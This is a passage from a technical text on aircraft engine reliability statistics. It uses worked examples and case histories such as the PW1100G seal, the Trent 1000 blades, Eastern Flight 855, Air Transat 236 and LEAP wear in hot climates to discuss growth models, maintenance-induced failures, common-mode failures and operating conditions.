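The current rate is therefore always β times the cumulative rate. This β describes the trend across successive failures, not the Weibull shape of any part. Suppose a new type of engine has 10 failures in its first 1,000 hours and improves with an exponent of 0.6.

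| Total hours | Expected failures so far | Cumulative rate per 1,000 hours | Current rate per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 10,000 | 40 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 158 | 1.6 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 631 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

In every row the current rate is 0.6 of the cumulative rate, so the cumulative rate overstates the present risk by two thirds. Collecting more data does not reduce this error. After a million hours the cumulative rate has a standard error of only about 4 percent, but it is still too high by two thirds.

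Crow's method also uses the order of failures. If a record stops at its *n*th failure, and the failures occurred at total times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *T*, the maximum-likelihood estimate is

β = *n* / Σ ln(*T*/*t*ᵢ)

For the machine with gaps of 500, 300, 200, 120, 60 and 20 hours between failures, a Weibull fit gave the same answer in either order, but Crow's formula gives different ones. In the order given, β is 3.9 and the current rate is about 19 failures per 1,000 hours. With the gaps reversed, β is 0.59 and the current rate is 2.9 per 1,000 hours. The average rate is 5 per 1,000 hours in both cases.

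Six failures are enough to show the direction of the trend here, but not its strength. The 90 percent interval for β runs from 1.3 to 5.9 for the deteriorating machine and from 0.19 to 0.89 for the improving one.

The power law gives an infinite failure rate at the very start and lets the rate fall toward zero indefinitely, whereas Nowlan and Heap's curve levels off above zero. The power law also shows a smooth decline, although corrections arrive in steps. Reliability stops improving when corrections stop. If the manufacturer freezes the design after 100,000 hours, the rate in the example should stay at about 0.95 instead of continuing down to 0.38, leaving aside any effects of age.

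Kamins compared a hyperbolic growth model with a learning curve in *Jet Fighter Accident/Attrition Rates in Peacetime*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The study found that the hyperbolic model represented trends more accurately and gave more meaningful confidence limits. But accident rates also depend on pilots and flying conditions, so we can't tell from this comparison which curve is best for engine parts.

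### The PW1100G seal that made matters worse

None of these curves allows for a correction that raises the failure rate, as a bad software fix can. In mid-2017 Pratt & Whitney modified its PW1100G-JM engine to make a knife-edge seal at the rear of the high-pressure compressor last longer. Engines with the modification entered airline service in December. By mid-February, four in-flight shutdowns or abandoned takeoffs had been linked to the modification, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2018).

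On 9 February 2018, the European aviation regulator warned in an emergency directive that engines from serial number P770450 onward were more likely to shut down, and that both engines on an aircraft could stop (EASA, 2018). American Machinist reported that Greg Hayes, the head of Pratt & Whitney's parent company, told investors the company had gone back to the previous seal.

In November the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; International Aero Engines (IAE) Turbofan Engines* (2018) attributed the shutdowns to certain parts that affected the seal's durability. The FAA told airlines to replace those parts in engines numbered P770450 to P770614, a range of 165 serial numbers. A pilots' union wanted a fixed deadline, but the FAA considered the next shop visit soon enough to replace the parts. The FAA called the order interim because the manufacturer was still developing a modification. The contaminated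 disk metal disclosed in 2023 was a separate defect.

The engine's earlier record could easily have hidden the problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that older engines had flown a million hours with 10 shutdowns and modified ones had flown 8,000 hours with 4. The combined rate would be 0.014 per 1,000 hours, not far above the old rate of 0.010, but the rate for modified engines alone would be 0.5, or 50 times the old rate. If the modification had made no difference, the chance of four or more shutdowns in 8,000 hours would be about 1 in 600,000. An operator who knows which engines were modified can therefore detect a bad change from only four shutdowns.

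That information may be hard to find. Hawaiian Airlines told the FAA that neither delivery papers nor maintenance records listed the affected part numbers individually. The FAA replied that airlines still had to verify their engines. Serial numbers were a partial substitute, but Pratt & Whitney's service bulletin covered engines from P770101 onward, 349 more than the directive did. The FAA left out those 349 engines because it knew of no affected parts in them. An analyst who counted them all as modified would have underestimated the modified engines' failure rate.

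### Repeated redesigns of the Trent 1000

The Rolls-Royce Trent 1000, which powers some Boeing 787s, has had trouble with several sets of blades. In the intermediate-pressure turbine, sulphidation, a form of chemical corrosion, cracked the blade shanks. Rolls-Royce issued a service bulletin introducing a new blade in November 2016, but many engines still had the old one. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2019-0261* (2019) was the seventh in a series on these blades that began in 2017.

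EASA first ordered airlines to remove the engines that were most exposed according to a model of corrosion and fatigue. It then restricted which engines could fly together on one aircraft, to reduce the risk of losing both. In its fifth directive, it replaced that restriction with limits on how many flights each engine could make before removal. In 2019 it extended the rules to a newer version, the Trent 1000 TEN, then lowered the limits and banned airlines from reinstalling used blades of the old design.

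Engines with the new blades were exempt. For engines without them, the permitted life was still getting shorter nearly three years after the first replacement blade became available. A forecaster who dated the improvement from the 2016 bulletin would have been years too early for those engines.

The engine's high-pressure turbine blades run about 200 degrees centigrade above their melting point and survive because cooler air flows through small holes in them. Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 durability* explains that some of the holes were poorly designed, which shortened the blades' lives, so the company redesigned them. Vibration also cracked blades in the intermediate-pressure compressor. Air & Cosmos International's *New blade certified for Rolls-Royce Trent 1000* reported a redesign of these blades for the Package C version, which then powered 170 of the 300 aircraft in service.

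The problem of short-lived blades continued with the TEN. From the start, Rolls-Royce told operators to expect only 1,000 flights from the engine's high-pressure turbine blades. It then sampled a few engines that had often flown near the top of their operating range. According to Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 TEN high-pressure turbine blade life-cycle update*, the sampling showed that a third of the fleet needed new blades even sooner.

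Problems later appeared in a different part of the engine. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Rolls-Royce Deutschland Ltd & Co KG* (2024) covered eight versions of the Trent 1000 after reports that low-pressure turbine blades had cracked and separated. The earlier blade redesigns did not address this failure mode. A good record after one correction is therefore weak evidence about faults elsewhere in the engine.

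Rolls-Royce's latest changes to the Trent 1000 are too recent to judge by their performance in service. Rolls-Royce (2025) announced certification of a first package of improvements in June 2025. The company expected it to double the engine's time on wing, the period an engine stays on the aircraft between shop visits. It expected a second package to add another 30 percent. FlightGlobal reported that the second package has a lighter shroud on the high-pressure turbine blade, which reduces centrifugal stress. Regulators certified that blade in December 2025, according to its *Rolls-Royce lifts Trent engine durability-improvement target*.

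In *Introducing the Trent 1000 XE*, Rolls-Royce promises up to three times the TEN's time on wing once both packages are in place. Doubling and then adding 30 percent gives 2.6 times, so to reach three times, the first package would have to somewhat more than double the time on wing. Rolls-Royce planned to start fitting the new blade in April 2026 to engines already in service, and to introduce the rest of the package in the second half of the year. On that schedule, the first of those engines would have flown with the new blade for only about six months by October 2026.

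Time on wing also differs from a failure rate. An engine could stay on the aircraft twice as long because its blades have a higher life limit, without becoming less likely to shut down in flight.

### How much of the old record still counts

When a manufacturer replaces one part of an engine with a new design, operating hours from before the change still count toward the failure rates of the unchanged parts, provided the new part doesn't alter the loads or temperatures around them. Those hours don't count toward the new part's failure rate, but they show how often the old part failed, which gives engineers a baseline for judging the replacement.

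Suppose a type of engine has flown a million hours with 100 failures, 60 from one blade and 40 from everything else. The overall rate is 0.10 per 1,000 hours. The manufacturer then redesigns the blade. Engineers sometimes estimate the new rate by assuming that the redesign removes a share, called the fix effectiveness factor, of the old failures.

| Effect of the redesign on blade failures | Blade failures per 1,000 hours | All engine failures per 1,000 hours |
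|---|---|---|
| Removes all of them | 0 | 0.040 |
| Removes 70% | 0.018 | 0.058 |
| No effect | 0.060 | 0.100 |
| Doubles them | 0.120 | 0.160 |

Deleting the 60 blade failures from the record assumes a perfect fix, as in the first row, while leaving them in is equivalent to choosing the third. The last row is plausible because a correction can increase failures, as happened with the PW1100G's seal. Nowlan and Heap also warn that solving a problem may take several attempts over two or three years, and that removing one failure mode may expose another. A manufacturer's record with earlier corrections of the same kind is probably the best guide to the share.

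Service experience with the new blade narrows the range only slowly. If it flies 20,000 hours without failing, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is 0.15 per 1,000 hours, well above the old blade's 0.06. Even the old blade would have a 30 percent chance of flying that long without a failure. It would take about 50,000 failure-free hours to show with 95 percent confidence that the new blade fails less often than the old one, and about 100,000 to show that it fails less than half as often.

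These calculations assume a constant hazard. If the 50,000 hours came from a hundred engines that had each flown 500 hours with the new blade, those hours would provide almost no evidence about wear-out. Nowlan and Heap therefore recommend that after a substantial modification, airlines reassess how the item's reliability changes with age.

Comparing modified with unmodified engines during the changeover can also mislead. If mechanics install the new part whenever an engine comes in for repair, the least reliable engines tend to get it first, which can make the modification look less effective than it is. Mechanics can also make mistakes while installing it. And if the manufacturer modifies the oldest engines first, the remaining ones are younger and may fail less often for that reason alone.

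The fleet's average failure rate will fall as more engines get the new part, but it will stop falling once they all have it. Projecting the decline beyond that point would assume another correction that may not exist.

Sorting hours by design becomes harder when there are many changes. One airline's Boeing 747s entered service in 1970, and by April 1976 it had authorized 1,781 changes to them, including 895 for unsatisfactory reliability, or nearly three a week. Treating each combination of changes as a separate aircraft would leave too few hours in each group. A workable compromise is to start a new count for the parts affected by a major change and pool the hours across minor ones. However, it can be hard to tell in advance which changes are major. The PW1100G's seal modification might well have seemed minor before the engines began to shut down.

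## Failures prevented and failures introduced by maintenance

Routine maintenance can also raise or lower a failure rate. Mechanics who replace a worn part in time prevent a failure. But they may have to take apart a working machine to reach the part, and they sometimes reassemble it wrongly.

### Replacing parts at a set age

If an airline removes every part that reaches age *T*, the failure rate is the chance that a part fails before *T*, divided by the average time it flies:

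failure rate = *F*(*T*) / ∫₀ᵀ *S*(*t*) d*t*

If United limited its JT8D-7 engines to 1,000 hours between shop visits, 30.8 percent would fail before reaching the limit, and the average engine would fly 838 hours between visits. Nowlan and Heap therefore put the failure rate at 0.37 per 1,000 hours, compared with 0.42 for a 2,000-hour limit. The table adds the 1,000-hour limit to the earlier comparison between no limit and a 2,000-hour limit, again for a million hours of flying.

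| Age limit | Failures | Working engines overhauled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 0 |
| 2,000 hours | 416 | 302 |
| 1,000 hours | 368 | 826 |

Lowering the limit from 2,000 hours to 1,000 prevents only 48 more failures and requires 524 more overhauls. That is about 11 extra overhauls for each additional failure prevented, compared with about two per failure prevented under the 2,000-hour limit. The calculation assumes that these engines perform as well after overhaul as any others leaving the shop. If more than about 9 in 100 of the extra overhauls introduced a new failure, they would cause more failures than they prevented.

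Differentiating the formula shows that raising the age limit *T* slightly increases the failure rate only if the hazard at *T* is higher than the average rate up to that age. A limit also helps only if enough parts survive to *T*, because it has no effect on those that have already failed. With a limit of 2,000 hours instead of 1,000, the JT8D-7's chance of failing in the 200 hours before the limit is 52 percent higher, but its overall failure rate is only 13.5 percent higher, partly because many engines never reach the later hours.

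Replacement can also restart infant mortality. Suppose that 1 percent of newly installed parts are faulty and fail at once, whether they replaced a failed part or an old one. The next table compares two kinds of part with the same average life of about 4,145 hours. One wears out, with a β of 3, and the other has a constant hazard.

| Replace at | Failures per 1,000 hours, part that wears out | Failures per 1,000 hours, constant hazard |
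|---|---|---|
| Failure only | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 2,000 hours | 0.044 | 0.248 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.020 | 0.253 |
| 500 hours | 0.023 | 0.263 |
| 250 hours | 0.041 | 0.283 |
| 100 hours | 0.101 | 0.343 |

For the part that wears out, a replacement limit of 1,000 hours cuts the failure rate by more than 90 percent. Shortening the limit below about 800 hours raises the rate again, because faulty replacements cause more failures than the shorter limit prevents. For the part with a constant hazard, any replacement limit increases the failure rate.

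Most complex equipment has no clear wear-out age, so it is closer to the right-hand column. Nowlan and Heap found that in many cases scheduled overhaul raised the failure rate of previously stable systems. An age limit can still work well for a single part inside such equipment, as it did for the Boeing 727's generator bearings. The airline then replaces only the part that wears out, although mechanics still have to open the unit to reach it.

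### Running the engine before it flies

Shops try to catch their own mistakes before an overhauled engine returns to service. They mount the engine in a test cell, an enclosed stand with its own fuel supply and instruments, and run it at several power settings. They measure its thrust, temperatures, vibration and oil pressure, and look for leaks.

Like other short acceptance runs, this one mainly catches gross errors. If an assembly fault takes an average of 10 running hours to stop an engine, with a constant hazard, only 26 percent of engines with that fault would fail during a three-hour run. Measurements and a careful inspection afterwards can reveal more of the faults.

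Inspecting an engine after a test run can matter as much as the run itself. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003), a proposal to change the ETOPS tests for the Boeing 777, reviewed 3,000-cycle tests of each of the aircraft's three original engine types. When engineers took the engines apart, they found conditions that they classed as minor deviations from normal. Some of the same conditions later caused shutdowns or diversions in service. These were tests of new designs rather than overhauled engines, but a maintenance shop that checks only whether an engine keeps running could also miss a developing fault.

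A test cell also can't check work that mechanics do later, such as connecting the engine to the aircraft's fuel and hydraulic lines. The FAA noted that shutdowns caused by improper maintenance, such as a badly assembled oil tube connection, tend to happen early in a flight.

### Waddington's bombers

The best-known evidence that inspections can cause breakdowns comes from the Second World War. The geneticist Conrad Waddington did operational research for the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command, whose aircraft hunted submarines. In July 1943 two of its squadrons at Ballykelly in Northern Ireland had about 40 Liberator bombers, but only about 20 were fit to fly at any given time.

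*The Waddington Effect, C4U-Compliance, and Subsequent Impact on Force Readiness* (Ignizio, 2010) reproduces the Waddington group's count of repairs in each 10 hours of flying after a scheduled inspection. Repairs jumped soon after an inspection, then declined to about 6 per 10 hours as the next inspection approached, at around 50 hours. Waddington concluded that inspection was "doing positive harm by disturbing a relatively satisfactory state of affairs".

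He also pointed out that breakdowns did not start to rise again as the next inspection approached. If the inspections had been removing wear that built up over 50 hours, breakdowns probably would have risen. The flat end of the curve suggests that the aircraft could safely have flown somewhat longer between inspections, but it doesn't show how much longer.

The jump in repairs has other possible explanations:

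- Inspectors may have found existing faults that the mechanics did not fix until later. The repairs would then follow the inspection without being caused by it.
- Crews may have looked harder for trouble on an aircraft that had just come out of maintenance, and reported defects they would otherwise have tolerated.
- Mechanics may have saved small jobs for the next inspection. That would lower the count at the end of each cycle and exaggerate the contrast with the beginning.
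- New parts fitted at the inspection may have had infant mortality of their own, even if the mechanics installed them perfectly.

The last explanation is still a reason to avoid frequent replacement, but the remedy would be better parts rather than better workmanship. To separate these causes, an analyst would need to know which components the mechanics had touched, because the extra failures should be concentrated there if disturbance caused them. A stronger test would be to vary the maintenance interval at random between similar aircraft, since faults that already existed would not depend on the schedule.

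According to Ignizio, Coastal Command inspected aircraft less often, but it also revised the list of components to check, reorganized the mechanics' work and wrote clearer instructions. The effective size of the fleet then grew by more than 60 percent. Ignizio considers the clearer instructions crucial, but the combined result can't show how much each change contributed.

The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), gives a different account of a very similar figure. It describes a five-month trial with No. 502 Squadron, which flew Whitley bombers. The researchers added flights until one aircraft was always waiting for mechanics, and an observer noted the state of every aircraft each half-hour. In three of the five months, the squadron beat its previous best flying effort per aircraft by 61 percent. The Air Ministry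 mainly credits flight planning, because the maintenance organization hardly changed except that it was now fully occupied.

If Ignizio's 60 percent comes from this trial, it measures how fully the squadron used its aircraft and mechanics, so it isn't evidence that fewer inspections led to fewer breakdowns. Neither account gives a breakdown rate for the period after the inspection interval changed. The repair curve is a good reason to suspect that inspections caused breakdowns, but the increase in flying does little to confirm this.

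The idea took a long time to spread. *Sometimes less is better*, an editorial from the lubrication engineers' society STLE, notes that Waddington's work stayed classified for 30 years and that Nowlan and Heap reached a similar conclusion independently.

### Eastern's missing oil seals

The evidence that maintenance caused failures was firmer at Eastern Air Lines, because investigators could examine the parts. Each of the airline's Lockheed L-1011 airliners had three Rolls-Royce RB211 engines. Each engine had a chip detector, a magnetic probe in the oil line that collects metal particles to give early warning of internal damage. Two rubber O-rings sealed the probe, and either one could prevent a leak on its own.

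Eastern originally removed and examined the detectors about every 90 flying hours. In September 1981, after several in-flight failures of RB211 engines, Rolls-Royce recommended a check about every 25 hours. Eastern began checking them roughly every 22 hours, which gave mechanics about four times as many opportunities to make a mistake.

Between that month and May 1983, the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, counted 12 incidents in which RB211 engines lost oil because of detectors or their seals. Eight led to an engine shutdown. Eastern's monthly records list 207 RB211 shutdowns from September 1981 to April 1983, so mistakes with this one small component caused about 4 percent of them. Maintenance errors of all kinds must have caused at least that share, though one airline with an unusual problem is a poor guide to the industry.

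The 4 percent also depends on what counts as a shutdown. Eastern had told its crews to shut down an engine at the first sign of vibration, and some of those warnings were false. Rolls-Royce excluded false alarms from its figure for Eastern, which was 0.27 per 1,000 hours in 1982, compared with an average of about 0.56 in Eastern's monthly reports. Excluding only the false alarms would make the detectors' share larger. But Rolls-Royce also excluded the shutdowns that the detectors caused. That is reasonable for judging the engine's design, but it makes the figure unsuitable for estimating a passenger's risk.

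Other airlines' records suggest that the work itself was not especially difficult. Three other US operators of the RB211 used much the same procedure as Eastern. Two had never had a shutdown related to the detectors, and the third had had four.

In December 1981, Eastern revised its instructions to require mechanics to fit new seals at every check and turn each engine with its starter to look for leaks. Eight more incidents followed. Each time, the airline and the FAA's inspectors blamed the individual mechanic and considered the procedure adequate. Yet the night shift's general foreman in Miami could not name any mechanic who routinely replaced the seals. Mechanics usually collected detectors with the seals already on them.

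### One mistake on three engines

Early on 5 May 1983, two mechanics in Miami had to change the engine detectors on an L-1011. NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) reports that the usual cabinet was empty, so one of them drew three detectors from the stock room. These were in sealed plastic packages and tagged as serviceable, but had no O-rings. He fitted two by feel, in engines 1 and 3, and his colleague fitted the third in engine 2. Neither mechanic checked for O-rings.

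They then turned each engine with its starter for about 10 seconds and saw no leak. The instructions did not specify how long to run the starter. After the accident, Eastern required at least 30 seconds and began supplying the O-rings in a separate package attached to the detector.

Leaving the detectors out would have been safer. A valve closes the oil line when no detector is present, and the engine can run for about five hours before the oil pressure warning comes on. A detector without seals holds the valve open, letting oil leak past it. On this flight, about 15 quarts of oil escaped from each of engines 1 and 3 in just over half an hour.

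The aircraft left for Nassau with 172 people on board. The crew shut down engine 2 when its oil pressure fell, and turned back to Miami. Then the gauges for all three engines showed no oil. The captain thought the instruments were faulty because he put the chance of all three engines running out of oil together at "one in millions". Engine 3 stopped about five minutes after the crew reported the readings, and engine 1 stopped five minutes later.

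The airliner descended without power from about 13,000 to 4,000 feet before the crew restarted engine 2, which they had shut down while it still had some oil. They landed on that engine alone, and nobody was injured.

The captain's estimate would have been cautious if the engine failures had been independent. Eastern had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981, and four of the earlier incidents involved missing seals, a rate of about 1 in 25,000 changes. If each omission had been independent, the chance of three on the same aircraft at least once in about 33,000 checks would have been about 1 in 500 million. But the omissions had the same causes. The detectors came from the same stock room, and both mechanics made the same assumption and relied on the same inadequate leak check.

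Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and the University of Bielefeld's *The Eastern Airlines L1011 Common Mode Engine Failure* uses that term for the accident.

### Mixed parts on Air Transat 236

In August 2001 both engines of an Air Transat Airbus A330 stopped over the Atlantic, although mechanics had made a mistake on only one of them. Days earlier they had replaced the right engine with a spare built to an older standard, and fitted the spare with a hydraulic pump from the engine they had removed. The pump was built to a newer standard and needed different fuel and hydraulic tubes.

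When the old fuel tube did not fit around the pump, the mechanics installed the newer one but kept the old hydraulic tube. Portuguese investigators found that the two tubes then rubbed together until the fuel tube cracked. The mechanics had learned during the job that a service bulletin covered the pump change, but nobody reviewed it.

On 24 August the aircraft was flying from Toronto to Lisbon with 306 people on board when the tube began to leak badly. The crew noticed that the right wing had less fuel than the left and opened a valve connecting the two sides, which sent fuel from the left wing toward the leak. The right engine ran out of fuel first, and the left followed about 13 minutes later. The crew glided for roughly 65 nautical miles and landed at Lajes in the Azores, and everyone survived.

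An analyst sorting the fleet's record by design would have had trouble classifying the right engine, because it had an older hydraulic tube beside a newer pump and fuel tube. Even excellent records for both the older and newer designs would have provided no evidence about the combination.

### Why shared errors matter so much

A twin-engine aircraft is safe far from an airport only if the failure of one engine makes the failure of the other hardly any more likely. Let *p* be the chance that a particular engine stops during a flight, and let *c* be the share of those failures whose cause also stops the other engine. For small values, the chance of losing both is roughly

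*p*² + *cp*

If each engine has a 1 in 50,000 chance of failing on a flight and all failures are independent, the aircraft will lose both engines about once in 2.5 billion flights. If 1 percent of failures affect both engines, it will lose both about once in 5 million flights, roughly 500 times as often. Making the engines twice as reliable would cut the rate of independent double failures to a quarter, but would only halve the rate of shared failures.

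The ordinary shutdown rate estimates *p* but provides no information about *c*. An airline could record hundreds of single shutdowns and no double ones and still have little idea how many of its failures might affect both engines. With 200 shutdowns, none from a shared cause, the 95 percent upper limit on *c* is about 1.5 percent, higher than the value in the example. Data from a young fleet with only a handful of shutdowns provide almost no information about *c*.

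### Keeping identical work apart

The ETOPS rules are meant to reduce the shared part directly. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008) describes their aim as preventing diversions and protecting the aircraft if it must divert. For twin-engine aircraft, the rules include maintenance practices designed to reduce human error.

The FAA's 2007 ETOPS rule restricts "dual maintenance", meaning work on the same or substantially similar critical systems during one maintenance visit. If a mistake could make the system fail, an airline may do such work only when it can't avoid it. It must then assign a different technician to each system, or have a second qualified person directly supervise a technician who works on both. In either case, a qualified person must test the systems on the ground, and in flight if the airline's program requires it.

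Doing the work on separate visits also helps because failures caused by maintenance tend to appear early. Suppose again that a mistake takes an average of 10 flying hours to stop an engine. If the airline waits 50 flying hours before doing the same job on the other engine, more than 99 percent of such mistakes on the first will already have stopped it. The total number of mistakes stays the same, but the aircraft is much less likely to fly with one in each engine.

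Using different technicians is a weaker safeguard. Eastern's L-1011 had three engines and was not covered by these rules, but two mechanics had shared the work and all three detectors still lacked seals. A second mechanic helps if the first is tired or careless, but helps much less if both are given the same defective parts or follow the same misleading practice. In that case, the ground test would be the main protection, provided it ran long enough for oil to leak. The restriction would have made no difference on the Air Transat aircraft, because the mechanics had changed only one engine and their mistake affected the other through the fuel system.

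## How flight length, climate and use change fleet failure rates

Two airlines can fly identical engines, maintain them equally well and still record different failure rates. One may make six short flights a day from hot, dusty airports while the other crosses an ocean once. Counting flying hours misses much of this difference, because some damage depends on the number of flights or on calendar time.

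### Cycles, hours and calendar time

An engine heats up and spins at high speed for takeoff, then slows and cools after landing. This cycle strains the metal about equally on short and long flights, and many repetitions cause fatigue cracks. Manufacturers therefore set life limits for disks and shafts in cycles. The consultancy Emerton's *Single aisle aircraft engines MRO* (2026) gives the usual limit for high-pressure parts as 15,000 to 20,000 cycles. An aircraft flying between New York and Washington might make 3,000 flights a year, so its parts would reach the lower limit in five years, while those of an aircraft on longer routes might take seven.

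| Damage builds up with | Main mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cycles | Heating and cooling, changes of speed, landing loads | Disks, shafts, tires |
| Hours | Creep (slow stretching of hot metal under load), oxidation, rubbing | Turbine blades, bearings |
| Calendar time | Corrosion, hardening of rubber | Seals, hoses, airframe parts |

Many parts belong in more than one row. The Trent 1000's turbine blades, for example, suffered from both corrosion and fatigue.

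Calendar time matters most when aircraft stand idle. According to Emerton, 648 aircraft with Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofans, or 28 percent of that fleet, were in storage in March 2025. They added no hours or cycles, but their rubber and metal parts could still deteriorate. If seals began to leak after such aircraft returned to service, the failure rate per flying hour would jump, even though flying had caused little of the damage.

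### Shutdowns in takeoff and climb

In its 2003 proposal on the Boeing 777, the FAA reported that engines shut down during takeoff at 6 to 16 times the average rate for the whole flight. During climb, the rate was 2.5 to 4.5 times the average. High thrust exposes some weaknesses, and many maintenance mistakes also show up early in the flight.

Takeoff still accounts for only a small share of all shutdowns because it is so short. If a two-hour flight includes one minute of takeoff and 20 minutes of climb, the FAA's multiples imply that 5 to 13 percent of shutdowns would happen during takeoff and 42 to 75 percent during climb.

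Data in the FAA and Aerospace Industries Association's *3rd Technical Report On Propulsion System and Auxiliary Power Unit* (2017) are roughly consistent with this. The report counts 334 turbofan shutdowns in 2012. Only 31 of them, about 9 percent, happened below 1,500 feet, and some of those may have been on approach.

Cruise has the fewest shutdowns, but it is the phase that matters most for a twin-engine aircraft far from an airport. It also has its own failure modes. The FAA's examples, trapped water freezing and parts binding, would be unlikely to show up on a test stand at sea level.

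### How a change of routes can halve the rate

Suppose an engine has a risk of failure of 0.00001 per flight, plus 0.000002 for every hour it flies. If each flight lasts *L* hours, then

failures per hour = 0.00001 / *L* + 0.000002

| Flight length | Failures per million hours | Failures per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 12 |
| 2 hours | 7 | 14 |
| 4 hours | 4.5 | 18 |
| 8 hours | 3.25 | 26 |
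| 12 hours | 2.83 | 34 |

If an airline switches from two-hour to eight-hour flights, its engine failure rate will fall from 7 to 3.25 per million hours with no change in the engine, but its rate per flight will nearly double. Both rates are correct, but the hourly rate is more useful for ordering spare engines, and a passenger would probably care more about the risk per flight.

An early record from flights of a single length can't separate the risk from takeoffs from the risk from hours flown. If every flight lasts two hours and the failure rate is 7 per million hours, all of the risk might come from takeoffs, or all of it from hours flown. The rate on eight-hour flights would be 1.75 per million hours in the first case and 7 in the second. The airline needs data from flights of a different length to find out which case is closer to the truth.

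The formula also assumes that every hour of cruise is equally risky. The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association describe a twin-engine aircraft that landed short of the runway after ice in its fuel caused both engines to lose power on approach. If a fault like this takes many hours of cold to develop, it might not appear in short-haul records.

### Thrust and heat

Two takeoffs may damage an engine unequally, even though each adds one cycle to its record. When an aircraft is light or the runway is long, pilots often use less than full thrust, so the turbine runs cooler and more slowly. The centrifugal load on a blade is proportional to the square of the shaft speed, so running 3 percent slower reduces the load by about 6 percent. Cooler metal also creeps and oxidizes more slowly.

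Hot weather has the opposite effect. Warm air is thinner, so an engine has to run hotter to produce the same thrust. Airlines track this through the exhaust temperature margin, the gap between the exhaust temperature at full takeoff thrust and the permitted limit. Engines run hotter as they wear, so the margin shrinks, and the airline removes the engine when too little is left.

The versions of the V2500-A5 have the same internal hardware and differ only in their control settings, so comparing them isolates the effect of thrust fairly well. According to Aircraft Commerce, a trade journal, the high-thrust versions start with less margin and sometimes need a shop visit because they run out of it, which is unusual for the others. All the versions lose margin faster in hot climates.

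Aircraft Commerce (2022) reported that the CFM LEAP-1A typically loses 15 degrees centigrade of temperature margin in its first 1,000 cycles and 5 degrees per 1,000 after that. The highest-thrust version starts with a margin of 43 to 53 degrees, which is projected to last 6,000 to 7,000 cycles. The lowest-thrust version starts with 85 to 95 degrees, which is projected to last 15,000 to 17,000. These projections are based on early wear rates and exclude all reasons for removing an engine other than lost margin.

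### Dust, salt and pollution

Dust does most of its damage near the ground. GE Aerospace's *FAA Certifies More Durable Hardware* explains that fine particles hang in the lowest few thousand feet of air, where engines can take them in during takeoff. A long cruise in clean air adds flying hours but little dust, so counting takeoffs from dusty airports measures exposure better than counting hours.

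Francesco Baccarani of the consultancy SGI Aviation told Aircraft Commerce that sand and pollution block the cooling holes in turbine blades, which then overheat, crack and burn. Dust also slowly degrades a protective coating in the turbine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Futuristic design or stability?*.

This damage usually takes thousands of flights, but it can happen much faster. The FAA and Aerospace Industries Association describe a twin-engine aircraft that was parked outside overnight in a sandstorm. On the next takeoff, both engines began to surge at 200 feet and the aircraft could not climb. The crew returned to the airport, and investigators found clogged cooling holes and severe heat damage in both turbines, a common-mode failure caused by the weather both engines had shared.

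Salt causes corrosion at ordinary temperatures, as it did in the compressor bleed systems at the base beside the ocean. In a hot turbine it can also combine with sulphur from fuel or polluted air to form sulphates. These may melt onto the blades and dissolve the oxide layer that protects the metal.

Heat also damages fuel nozzles after the engine stops. Fuel left in a hot nozzle bakes into carbon, a process called coking, and the deposit can restrict fuel flow and reduce thrust. This damage depends on the number of shutdowns, so it tends to build up faster per flying hour on short flights.

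### The LEAP in hot and dusty regions

CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and Safran, makes the LEAP-1A for the Airbus A320neo and the LEAP-1B for the Boeing 737 MAX. The LEAP-1A entered service in August 2016. FlightGlobal reported that regulators' directives gave the first public sign of early wear in harsh climates in 2021, and that GE's head of engineering, Mohamed Ali, told investors in March 2023 that the engine's time on wing fell short, ["particularly in the Middle East and India"].

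The clearest public evidence of a regional difference comes from EASA, the European regulator. *Airworthiness Directive 2022-0009R1* (2022) followed reports that cracked high-pressure turbine blades were found on engines that had flown extensively in the Middle East and North Africa. *Airworthiness Directive 2025-0171R2* (2026) covers the same six blade part numbers on engines flown from South Asia. In both, EASA counts takeoffs from the region as "critical departures". Once a blade passes the limit on these departures, airlines must inspect it by a set total number of cycles.

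| Region | Takeoffs there before the rule applies | First inspection, high-thrust engines | First inspection, low-thrust engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle East and North Africa | More than 800 | By 1,750 cycles | By 2,600 cycles |
| South Asia | More than 1,100 | By 2,500 cycles | By 5,100 cycles |

After their first inspection, high-thrust engines need another every 150 cycles and low-thrust engines every 300. In South Asia, low-thrust engines can fly about twice as long as high-thrust ones before the first inspection, so thrust seems to matter as much as region.

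These limits include a safety margin and are not measured lives. EASA also set the South Asian limits more than three years later, when it presumably knew more about how the cracks grow. Because each directive counts only takeoffs in its own region, a blade with 700 takeoffs in the Gulf and 1,000 in India would be below both limits, despite 1,700 takeoffs in harsh conditions.

EASA also takes into account that two engines on the same aircraft are exposed to the same climate. If inspectors find serious enough damage in one engine, the airline must inspect the other within five cycles, unless it has inspected that engine recently or the engine has flown few cycles. If the second engine also has serious damage, the airline must remove one of them before the next flight.

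Published figures for time on wing are much rougher. Emerton expects a mature LEAP to last 15,000 to 20,000 cycles in normal conditions, and cites one operator, Ascend Airways, that got 30 percent less time on wing in harsh conditions. Visual Approach's *Wave of early LEAP-1A/1B shop visits frustrating operators* put early shop visits at 2,000 to 6,000 cycles, with operators planning on about 4,000, but did not separate the figures by region.

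Climate explains only part of the shortfall. Aircraft Commerce describes a ceramic lining around the turbine blades that broke away after just 300 to 2,800 cycles. An engine that lost the lining immediately lost about 30 degrees of temperature margin, as much as in 6,000 cycles of normal wear. CFM responded with a series of redesigned linings, and by the end of 2022 more than 88 percent of the fleet had a thinner, more durable layer. Blaming dust for every early removal would therefore have exaggerated its effect.

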